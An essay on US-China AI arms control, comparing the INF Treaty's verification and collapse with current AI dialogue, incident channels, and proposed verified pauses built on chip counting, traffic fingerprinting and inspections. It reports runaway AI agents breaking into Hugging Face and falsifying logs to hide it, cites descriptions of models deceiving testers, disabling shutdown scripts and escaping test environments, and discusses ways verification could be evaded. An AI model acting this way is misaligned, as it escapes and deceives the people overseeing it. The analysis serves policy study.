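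Soviet acceptance of inspectors removed an obstacle that had blocked earlier agreements. The National Security Archive's documents show that Moscow surprised the Americans by accepting their proposal for inspections at any time and place, and was willing to go further than Washington was. Gorbachev probably had less fear of what inspectors might find because he did not expect an attack. His aide Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in his diary that Gorbachev believed nobody would attack the Soviet Union even if it disarmed completely. However, Gorbachev did not extend this openness to the biological weapons programme.

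The American missiles gave Moscow a reason to bargain, but it took a new leader to act on it. Neither would probably have been enough alone, and the United States controlled only the missiles. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to obtain a similar agreement by pressure.

### The Russian missile and the end of the treaty

By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed all 2,692 declared missiles. According to Daniel Coats, the American director of national intelligence, Russia began secretly developing a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s. The treaty allowed tests of sea- and air-launched missiles from a fixed launcher on land. Coats said that Russia first tested the 9M729 from such a launcher at ranges well over 500 kilometres, then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher at ranges under 500 kilometres. Each kind of test could pass as legal,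 but together they gave Russia a mobile land-based missile of a banned range.

The tests began in 2008. The Obama administration told Congress of its concerns in late 2011, raised them with Russia in May 2013 and publicly accused Russia in July 2014. Some senators suspected that the administration had kept quiet to protect another arms treaty. Rose Gottemoeller, then a senior State Department official, said that the United States did not know until later in the test series that Russia was launching the missile from the ground. In late 2015 she still thought that exposure was discouraging Russia from deploying the missile, but Russia deployed it a year later.

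The inspections ended seven years before the first known tests of the 9M729, but they might not have detected the missile even if they had continued. Inspectors could visit only sites linked to the old missiles, and the monitors at Votkinsk were looking for ballistic missiles.

Russia denied everything at first. After Washington named the missile in 2017, Russia admitted that it existed but said that its longest flight had covered less than 480 kilometres. It also accused the United States of breaking the treaty with target rockets for missile defence tests, armed drones, and missile defence launchers in Romania. The accusation about the launchers was the hardest to dismiss, because the same type of launcher can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from American ships. Washington replied that the land version lacked the necessary software and equipment, but the Congressional Research Service notes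 that Russia would be difficult to convince. Many limits on AI would also depend on differences in software that outsiders cannot see.

In January 2019 Russia reportedly offered to display its 9M729 missile if the United States would demonstrate that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. American officials refused because looking at a missile does not show how far it can fly, and they demanded that Russia destroy the 9M729. The United States suspended the treaty in February and left it on 2 August 2019. *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (Woolf, 2019) cites two Democratic members of Congress who objected that leaving gave Russia a "free pass" when it deserved punishment. Their objection was reasonable, since Russia no longer had to hide its production of the missiles. Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died* traces events up to the arrival of Russia's newer Oreshnik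 missile in Belarus.

The treaty still achieved a great deal before it failed. Twenty years passed between its entry into force and the first suspicious tests, and 28 before Russia deployed the new missile. By late 2018 Russia had several battalions of the 9M729, whereas the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty. Defense Secretary James Mattis said in 2017 that the violation gave Russia no significant military advantage, though he feared it would undermine other agreements. A slow response was tolerable because a few cruise missiles changed the military balance so little. Six years passed between the first suspicious test and a public accusation, which would be far too long with frontier AI.

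### China outside the treaty

The treaty bound the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, but no other country that built the missiles it banned. Russia was the first to complain, in 2007, when its defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, told his American counterpart that Russia wanted to leave so that it could counter Iran, Pakistan and China. That October President Putin proposed a worldwide ban, as Brookings recounts. The United States supported the proposal at the United Nations, but no other country joined.

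China built a large force of the missiles that the treaty banned for the United States and Russia. The Russian analyst Andrey Baklitskiy, quoted in TRT World's *China rebukes US for 'Open Skies Treaty' withdrawal*, wrote that the treaty "acted as a security guarantee for China" because it limited the threat from both rivals. When President Trump announced in October 2018 that he would end the treaty, he cited China's missiles as well as Russia's violation, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*.

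The same difficulty contributed to the end of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, in February 2026. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA's *Why China mattered in the expiry of the last US–Russia nuclear treaty* (2026) reports that some American analysts no longer want limits that bind only the United States and Russia while China expands its arsenal. China refuses to join such talks. Its official reason, given in People's Daily Online's *Who is undermining guardrails of nuclear arms control?*, is that the United States and Russia hold roughly 90 per cent of the world's nuclear weapons and should reduce them first. That argument is reasonable for nuclear warheads but not for land-based intermediate-range missiles, because the United States and Russia had destroyed all of theirs by 1991 and China still did not join.

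It is less clear how much the treaty handicapped the United States against China. American ships and aircraft could legally carry missiles of the ranges the treaty banned on land, and land-based ones would have needed an Asian ally willing to host them. China's missiles were a real reason to revise the treaty, but Russia's violation made it much easier for the United States to abandon it.

An AI agreement between the United States and China would not face this problem at first, because no third country is near the frontier. The risk would grow with time, but a pause of a year or two would give an outsider much less time to catch up than the decades China had to build missiles while the INF Treaty was in force. An agreement among democracies alone, such as the second step of Amodei's plan, would leave China outside from the start. The INF Treaty had no rule for relaxing its limits if an outsider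 built up its forces, though the two parties could agree to amend it, or either could leave with six months' notice. An AI agreement could specify in advance how far an outsider can progress before the limits loosen.

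## What the United States and China have agreed on AI so far

Since 2023, the leaders of the United States and China have endorsed human control of nuclear weapons, set up a dialogue on AI and promised a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. None of this limits the AI that either country may build. The two countries have agreed on nothing comparable to the INF Treaty, which let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's missile bases up to 20 times a year. China has been behind in AI capability throughout this period, but Xi Jinping has publicly called for cooperation on AI safety while President Trump has rejected global regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

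### The talks of 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit near San Francisco in November 2023 that their governments would discuss AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both sides called the meeting "constructive" (Xu and Yang, 2024, *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation*), but it created no obligations for either government.

According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the talks as a way to manage risks from AI. Beijing seemed to treat them more as a way to steady relations in general, as it had with earlier climate talks. In its account of the meeting, which Geopolitechs translated, China called for the United Nations to lead on AI governance and took a "stern stance" on American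 restrictions. A Chinese statement in August pointed to a second round, but none took place before Biden left office.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this in their own accounts of the meeting, but they signed no treaty and set up no way to verify compliance. The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, so either country may still use AI to detect an incoming attack or to advise a leader who has minutes to respond.

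Scholars at Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, think a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and would rather look for red lines both sides can accept. Their colleague Sun Chenghao wants to extend the Lima statement to other nuclear powers, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 revived the talks. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published on 17 May, presented the trip as a success for American workers, farmers and industry. Two days later, in answer to a question, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the leaders had also agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

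The first round took place in September, during trade consultations shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pushed there for an incident channel. This put AI safety on the same agenda as tariffs, although Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* had recommended keeping talks about AI risk separate from any about export controls.

After the summit, each government published its own text. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and they nearly match. Both provide for a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. In the American version, the two countries "established" the dialogue and would hold the next exchange "by November 2026", while in the Chinese version they agreed to establish it and would hold the exchange in November.

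The larger difference is over the name. Trump prefers "super intelligence", or SI, to "artificial intelligence", and the White House announced that both sides had agreed to use his term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", Mint reports, and kept writing "AI". Most researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, so the two governments could later disagree over whether a limit on "SI" covers every chatbot or no system that yet exists.

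Neither text defines an incident or sets a date for opening the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, says it is also unclear what kinds of notice the two governments would give each other. Trump said at the summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

### The unwritten understanding in Shenzhen

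Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The day after the meeting, Bessent told the television channel CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human control of military AI, which was the most specific result.

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent describing the agreement in three ways. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A small drone that chose its own target would violate the first version but perhaps not the other two.

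No written statement from the talks contains the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. On the Chinese side, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) says Xi urged both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. China may well have agreed to what Bessent described, since it had already accepted the same principle for nuclear weapons. But without a text, each government can later describe the understanding as it likes.

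Human involvement is also a weak standard, because an officer who approves every recommended strike within two seconds would meet it while having little control over the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its adversaries, and that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

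Military contacts between the two countries that autumn mostly concerned dangers older than AI. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) lists talks on crisis communication in Washington in early November and on unsafe encounters in Shanghai later that month. The two militaries are also working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, but disagreement among American officials has slowed progress. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

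### How an incident channel would work

In July 2026, the nearly 700 runaway OpenAI agents that alarmed Amodei broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide the break-in. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If such agents had entered a Chinese power company's network, Beijing could easily have mistaken the accident for an American attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that no attack was under way.

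Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for a channel to work, both countries would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents to their own governments, because a government can't warn of an incident it hasn't heard about. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Each would also need technical staff to send and receive the notices, perhaps in its existing AI safety institute.

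Suppose an American company's agents escape from a test and get into the network of a hospital in Wuhan. The company notices and tells the US government within hours. Officials there decide the incident is above the threshold, and their staff tell their Chinese counterparts which machines the agents are using and how to block them. The Chinese staff check this against the hospital's records while the company shuts the agents down. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thinks word should quickly reach both countries' leaders if an incident touches nuclear command systems.

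The hard part is deciding which incidents require notice. Triolo would probably include any case where an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would mean fewer notices and require companies to reveal less about their failures. But an agent that copies files without damaging anything looks just like espionage, so some of the most easily misunderstood incidents would go unreported.

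Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body to run the channel, modeled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the American and Chinese militaries discuss unsafe encounters at sea. The new body would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set the procedure for notices and review each incident afterwards. The reviews would probably build the most trust, because a government that had passed off an attack as an accident would have to defend that claim to technical experts.

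The channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need to make a habit of talking before an emergency.

### Why a warning needs less trust than a limit

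How much trust an agreement needs depends on what a state stands to lose if the other side cheats. Let *G* be what a state gains by complying when the other side complies too, and *L* what it loses by complying when the other side does not. If the chance that the other side complies is *p*, complying is worthwhile when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which means

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*)

The numbers in this example are invented. A government that honestly reports an escaped agent reveals a few technical details and suffers some embarrassment, so *L* might be 1. If the other government believes the report and does not retaliate, *G* might be 20. Reporting is then worthwhile if there is more than a 5 per cent chance that the other side will act in good faith. For a limit on AI capability, *G* might also be 20, but a state that kept to the limit while its rival cheated could lose its lead.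 If that loss is 30, the state needs to be more than 60 per cent confident that its rival will comply. If it expects cheating to give the rival a decisive strategic advantage, *L* might be 1,000, and it needs to be 98 per cent confident.

Receiving a warning can take more trust than sending one. A hospital loses little by believing the notice, because it should disconnect the affected machines whether the intrusion is an accident or an attack. But a general whose missile-warning system has just failed may lose the ability to respond if he believes a false notice and waits. The channel therefore needs the most trust in the emergencies where it could prevent the most harm.

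A warning system also leaves the leading country in front, whereas a limit may lock in its lead or reverse it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says that China is still close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. China has little reason to accept a limit that would keep it in second place. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes Trump more willing to allow talks, but Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

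Brookings recommends starting with regular exchanges among technical experts, without trading concessions. Red lines and limits on releasing models would come only after the two sides had built a minimum of trust. The exchanges could sensibly start with misuse by terrorists and criminals, which scholars at Tsinghua CISS consider the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. Neither government gains when a criminal uses AI to attack the other's hospitals. Details of how to stop such attacks are more sensitive because they may also reveal how to carry them out.

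### Each government's grounds for distrust

American officials, including McGuire, complain that China used the earlier talks to press for relief from chip controls instead of discussing risk. The Chinese account of the Geneva meeting partly supports this complaint. It includes objections to American restrictions, but it also records that both sides recognised the risks of AI. McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows, though he sees some value in dialogue for building confidence.

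Bessent, who has done more than anyone else in the administration to set up the dialogue, warned in November against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries. He calls Chinese models "dangerous", says attackers are using them, and thinks the American lead is the best defence.

Chinese officials fear American models in much the same way. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. Beijing also suspects that American safety proposals are meant to hold China back, and Amodei's plan, which includes chip controls, did nothing to ease that suspicion. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that when a safety proposal also seeks to preserve American leadership, Beijing is likely to judge both its safety benefits and its competitive effects.

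The timing of American policy has strengthened this suspicion. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in data centres abroad, and two Chinese ministries objected. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said on 1 December that the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China", but he also insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region. A Chinese official could believe both statements and still conclude that Washington intends to keep China behind in AI.

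Inspection could reassure Americans who fear that China would secretly break a limit, but it would do little to persuade Chinese officials who object to the limit's purpose, because even a perfectly verified freeze would leave China behind.

### China's own rules on AI

China regulates AI more heavily than its reputation as a reckless competitor suggests, but its binding rules mostly cover products for the public, not the development of frontier AI.

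| Measure | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for Generative AI Services | Binding | Public services in mainland China: security assessments and filings before launch, training data, content, labelling |
| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | Government policy | Developers' ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Advisory | Risks from AI and recommended safeguards |
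| Guides to deploying and developing agents, July and September 2026 | Advisory; the second was a draft for consultation | Practical security advice |
| National standard for agent safety | Will be mandatory; officials are still drafting it | Safety of AI agents |

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is the best evidence that the two countries worry about similar things. TC260, a national standards committee, wrote it under the guidance of China's internet regulator. The framework describes models that deceive their testers, hide their real abilities, disable their shutdown scripts and break out of test environments into real systems. It also warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that people may become unable to predict or control where this leads. These dangers are close to the ones that led Amodei to propose a slowdown.

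Beijing has considered loss of control since at least 2024. The first version of its framework, published that year, included the possibility that a future AI might copy itself and seek power, and the 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times. The latest version also lists foreign export controls as a safety risk, because they can cut off supplies of chips, software and services. This is a practical risk for companies that depend on foreign chips, though Americans may see its inclusion in a safety document as political.

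The framework is not legally binding. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, compared it to a measuring stick in a state television interview that the website 华侨网 (2026) reprinted. Regulators can judge companies against it, so companies still have some reason to comply.

The binding measures apply when a company offers an AI service to the public. A company could use a powerful model internally to build the next one without offering a service. Even publishing a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, may not clearly count as a service. Once a company does offer one, regulators can examine how it trained the model, but Zhao points out that no independent evaluator has a continuing right to be inside the company during development. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that China has not proposed such evaluators and relies instead on developers'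 obligations, state-backed standards and outside testing. The United States does not require them either.

If Beijing agreed to limit frontier AI, it could probably impose the limit on its companies faster than Congress could pass a law. But foreigners would have more trouble checking whether it had, because China has no independent courts or free press to expose a secret exemption.

### China's proposals for a world AI body

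China wants the main rules to come from an international body. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that after Amodei and other heads of American companies called for a slowdown, China's foreign ministry replied that "no single country or enterprise" could find effective solutions alone and that the United Nations should play the main role. In 2025 China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. The safety framework describes it as an authoritative and open platform that could help countries coordinate their rules and technical standards.

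There is a fair argument for a world body on AI, since an AI accident could harm countries that build no frontier AI and have no say in how others build it. Such a body would also suit China, which would have more influence among many members than under rules that American companies drew up. But it would struggle to restrain the United States or China, the two countries that matter most. Both can veto action by the UN Security Council, and Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

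### Whether a pact can work without trust

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two governments can still make a useful agreement. She proposes that they agree in advance on warning signs of catastrophe, and that each slow or pause specified work when those signs appear, rather than negotiate how fast AI may advance. Verification would be imperfect, but cheating would be easy enough to detect, and have serious enough consequences, that complying would make strategic sense.

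The 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests lasted even though the United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other, because each could detect the other's violations with its own instruments.

Most of Wagman's warning signs are harder to detect than a nuclear explosion. She lists a growing share of AI research done by AI, attempts by models to manipulate their tests, rapid progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities, unusual increases in compute use, and methods that make it harder for people to see what AI systems are doing. Only the increase in compute use is likely to be visible from abroad, and it might have an innocent commercial explanation. Evidence of the others would be in the AI company's own records, so a rival government would have to trust the company or an evaluator who worked inside it.

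Punishing cheating is also difficult. Wagman used to work on international rules against money laundering. Countries that fail to meet those rules can be put on a list that makes foreign banks wary of them. That threat works well against a small country that needs foreign banks. The United States and China would have to punish each other, and the United States already denies China its best chips. It could promise to relax those controls if China complied and restore them if China cheated, but China would keep the chips it had already received.

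## Proposals for a verified pause by the United States and China

The United States and China have not agreed to any limits on frontier AI, but two groups of American researchers have designed a verified pause in some detail. The AI Futures Project published a scenario called Plan A in July 2026. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to kill everyone, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Both designs assume that China is behind in AI, and the United States would lose its lead under either one. Both groups accept that loss because they think a race to superintelligence endangers everyone, including the winner.

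### The steps of Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a recommendation in the form of a story. In it, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The American government makes wise decisions throughout, but China behaves as the writers think it would, which includes cheating when that benefits it. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains that they expect China to sign because its leaders share some of the American fears about AI and, since they are losing the race, would gain from an enforced tie.

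The deal starts with hardware. Each government declares its compute, and together they take control of the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones. They then move nearly all the chips into licensed data centres, or "whitesites", which the other country's auditors may inspect. Auditors in the chip factories also check that new chips go to these data centres.

The first agreement is crude because the two governments put it together in a hurry. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as a stopgap that later develops into a mature system. During this first pause, companies stop training new models but keep running existing ones. According to Semafor, the aim is to build safeguards around development before it resumes.

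In the story, training resumes in the early 2030s under a ceiling on capability, which both governments raise at the same time and by the same amount. American and Chinese companies still build and sell the models, but they must publish how they train them and what they are researching. In the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, the two governments pause again and use enormous numbers of these systems to work on making superintelligence safe. This succeeds by about 2040. If it did not, the pause could continue indefinitely, according to an interview with the project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

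Plan A includes a restart because the project expects any such treaty to fail eventually. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people can slow superintelligence down but not prevent it. Alexander points out that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A long halt would also give a secret AI project more time, while better chips and methods would allow dangerous training at smaller and smaller sites.

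The last set of measures prepares for the agreement's collapse. By the 2030s both countries would have far more compute than when they signed, so a new race would be faster than the one they had stopped. Plan A therefore makes the new compute easy to destroy. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where each could destroy the other's without starting a world war. Each country would also hold switches that could turn off the other's chips.

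### The draft treaty of 2025

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that could last for decades. The agreement would limit the number of floating-point operations, the basic calculations that AI chips perform, that can be used in training.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
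| Up to 10²² | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, approved techniques only, and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³, to improve a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

The ban is strict. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. The ban would let people keep using those models but not build new ones on that scale.

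To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to be in a declared site within 120 days. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so the owner of a smaller cluster could hardly break the ban. Governments would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, which is practical because Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones.

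The draft treaty also restricts research, because better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by about two thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without telling the inspectors. The restrictions cover work on better general-purpose training methods, training spread over many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Researchers could still work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis.

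An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It could act only by consensus, and either member could veto decisions of the technical body that manages inspections. Members would respond to violations first with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the forbidden project by other means. Since the council could not act against one of its own members, a violation by either country would leave the other to respond alone.

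The draft concentrates on training because existing models did not seem able to contribute much to AI research in August 2025. That assumption already looks outdated, since a year later Amodei cited models' ability to contribute to this research as a reason to slow down. Scher and colleagues had warned that if models gained this ability, governments would also have to control what finished models do, which is harder to inspect.

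### What counting chips can show

Counting chips needs no new technology, and inspectors could begin at once. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspectors visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) likewise lists the amount and location of compute among the things governments can verify now or soon.

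Counting declared chips would not reveal undeclared ones, and nobody outside China has a reliable total to compare the count with. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* treats the total as an open question. If China declared a million chips but had 1.2 million, inspectors could confirm every entry in the register and still miss a sixth of China's chips.

Large sites are hard to hide because they use so much land and electricity. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. But on their assumptions about chip performance, 1,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days, so a site that agencies might well miss could break the treaty's central rule.

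The violator would get a model comparable to those of 2025, unless its methods were much better. Superintelligence would presumably take far more compute, and Plan A relies on this difference. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and it wants to keep any hidden project using the remaining 1.5 per cent far behind the legal projects. According to a reply on the AI Futures Project's behalf in a discussion of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a hidden project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal, and a 10 per cent chance of reaching AI at the level of top experts, undetected, before 2040.

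That estimate depends on how much a small project could achieve with a better algorithm. In the debate under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argues that somebody will probably discover a method that needs only modest hardware, so governments should stop researchers from sharing their work. Kokotajlo replies that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant points out that secrecy would not protect the two governments from each other. If Chinese and American officials sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of the new method and could run it in secret.

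### Checking what the chips are doing

A data centre running a finished model for customers looks much like one training a new model. Inspectors can tell them apart by how much data the chips exchange. During training, thousands of chips constantly send one another updates to the model, whereas a chip running a finished model mostly receives questions and sends back answers.

If a model has a trillion adjustable numbers, each stored in one byte, a full update is a terabyte. If inspectors limit each rack of chips to 10 megabytes a second, which is plenty for text, sending one update takes about 28 hours. Ordinary training needs many updates an hour. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on AI chips in which such limits separated training from ordinary use. Developers could try to get around the limits by exchanging updates rarely or compressing them, and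 nobody knows how well that would work for the most advanced models.

A second approach records the traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device on every wire that carries information into or out of a data centre. The device calculates a short fingerprint of the data, which would change if the data were changed. The inspector keeps the fingerprints and later picks some of them and demands the matching data, which the operator has stored. A computer with no outside connection then runs the declared model on the recorded question. If the result doesn't match the recorded answer, the operator has to explain the difference.

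Random sampling limits the work this takes. If inspectors recheck one record in a thousand, an operator who slips in 1,000 false ones has a 37 per cent chance of escaping detection, and one who slips in 5,000 has less than a 1 per cent chance. These odds apply only to wires with a device on them. An earlier version of the paper, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), does not cover undeclared chips.

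*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that inspectors could still miss secret work if they relied on simpler checks that show only the total computing used, or the share that went to training.

| Method | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Declared chips are still there | Available now |
| Switching chips off under supervision | Nothing is running on them | Available now |
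| Limits on data exchanged between chips | Large-scale training would be very slow | Experiments and prototypes |
| Traffic fingerprints and repeated calculations | Declared models produced the recorded answers | Prototypes, no full-scale trial |
| Tamper-resistant controls inside chips | Chips obey limits even without an inspector present | Two to five years away, by a 2024 estimate that Scher and colleagues still used in 2025 |

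According to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, the recording devices still lack, among other things, hardware fast enough for the traffic, a way to manufacture it in quantity, and a demonstration in a real data centre. The AI Futures Project expects suitable equipment to take one or two years. Rodriguez and Cox put its cost at a few billion dollars initially, plus 0.1 to 1 per cent of the price of each new data centre. This is cheap, but a deal signed now would have to start without the equipment. Under the draft treaty, operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

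### Hidden sites and frightened witnesses

Both designs depend on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to catch what counting and technical checks miss, which puts an open society at a disadvantage. An American company building a secret data centre would need permits, electricity and hundreds of workers, any of whom could go to a newspaper or a court. In China, the authorities can censor newspapers, arrest workers who speak out and classify electricity records.

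The draft treaty is meant to even this out. Each country may use satellites, thermal images and intercepted signals to look for hidden sites, and neither may interfere with the other's search. A witness who reports a violation can claim asylum for the whole family and safe passage out of the country, and punishing a witness violates the treaty. Inspectors may also interview AI researchers. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, few enough to follow what many of them are doing. If a team of specialists all stopped publishing and changed employers in the same month, it would attract attention.

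These provisions would probably work less well in China than in the United States. Asylum helps only a witness who can leave the country or send a message safely. The researcher's own government may also supervise the interviews. This is a sensible precaution against abuse in a democracy, but it would silence most people in a dictatorship.

The weakest provision covers surprise inspections. A country must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but only after the Executive Council has approved the visit by consensus. China and the United States could therefore each veto a search on their own territory. The Soviet Union demanded such a veto in the test ban talks and eventually dropped it. A veto would look suspicious, and the other country could act on that suspicion, but it would still not know what was in the building.

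Plan A relies more on sales records. Nvidia and TSMC have records of who bought most of the world's advanced chips, and these are harder for Beijing to control because they are outside China. But they don't show where a chip goes after smugglers resell it, and they don't cover chips that Huawei designs and Chinese factories make. The export controls that Amodei favours slow China down today, but they conflict with this approach because they also encourage China to build a chip industry whose output only Beijing can count.

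China has its own reasons to worry that the United States would put a forbidden project in one of its many classified data centres. The draft treaty allows lighter inspection of sites that matter to national security, since no military would accept full inspection, and either government would be most likely to put a forbidden project at such a site.

### What inspectors would learn

For any training run between the two thresholds, the draft treaty gives inspectors access to all the code and data. They must work under supervision and may not take storage devices away. These rules would protect a large data set, but an inspector could memorise a useful training method and write it down later. Information would mostly flow from the leader to the follower, so the United States, as the leader, has more to lose.

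Engineers have ways to reduce how much sensitive data inspections expose. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that separates collecting evidence from evaluating it, so that inspectors hold digital fingerprints and the sensitive data goes only to sealed machines. Zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical technique, might eventually let an operator prove that it had followed the rules without revealing the data. At present they take far too much computing to cover everything a data centre does.

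Plan A instead makes companies publish their research, which leaves little for spies to steal because the trailing country already gets most of what it wanted. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson worries that China would catch up in methods and nearly catch up in compute, and that its larger industrial base might then give it a decisive strategic advantage if the deal collapsed. He still supports the basic plan because he thinks it reduces the danger of AI escaping human control more than it increases the danger of Chinese domination.

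Under the deal, each country would have to trust that the other's declaration was nearly complete, that the recording devices covered every wire, and that nobody had bribed the inspectors. Alexander therefore goes too far in calling the deal "trustless", meaning that each country would benefit even if it expected the other to cheat as hard as it could. The designs reduce the need for trust by letting each country use equipment it built itself and by overlapping several methods, so that a cheating country would have to defeat all of them. The project's own estimates are a 10 per cent chance that a hidden project succeeds by 2040 and a chance of about 50 per cent that the deal dissolves or badly weakens, which suggests that secret cheating is the smaller problem.

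### What happens if the deal collapses

If the agreement provided only for monitoring, a government that sent the inspectors home would still have all its chips in working order. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform the forbidden 10²⁴ operations in under three hours, and a run 100 times larger in about 12 days. The other country would be warned immediately but would have very little time to respond.

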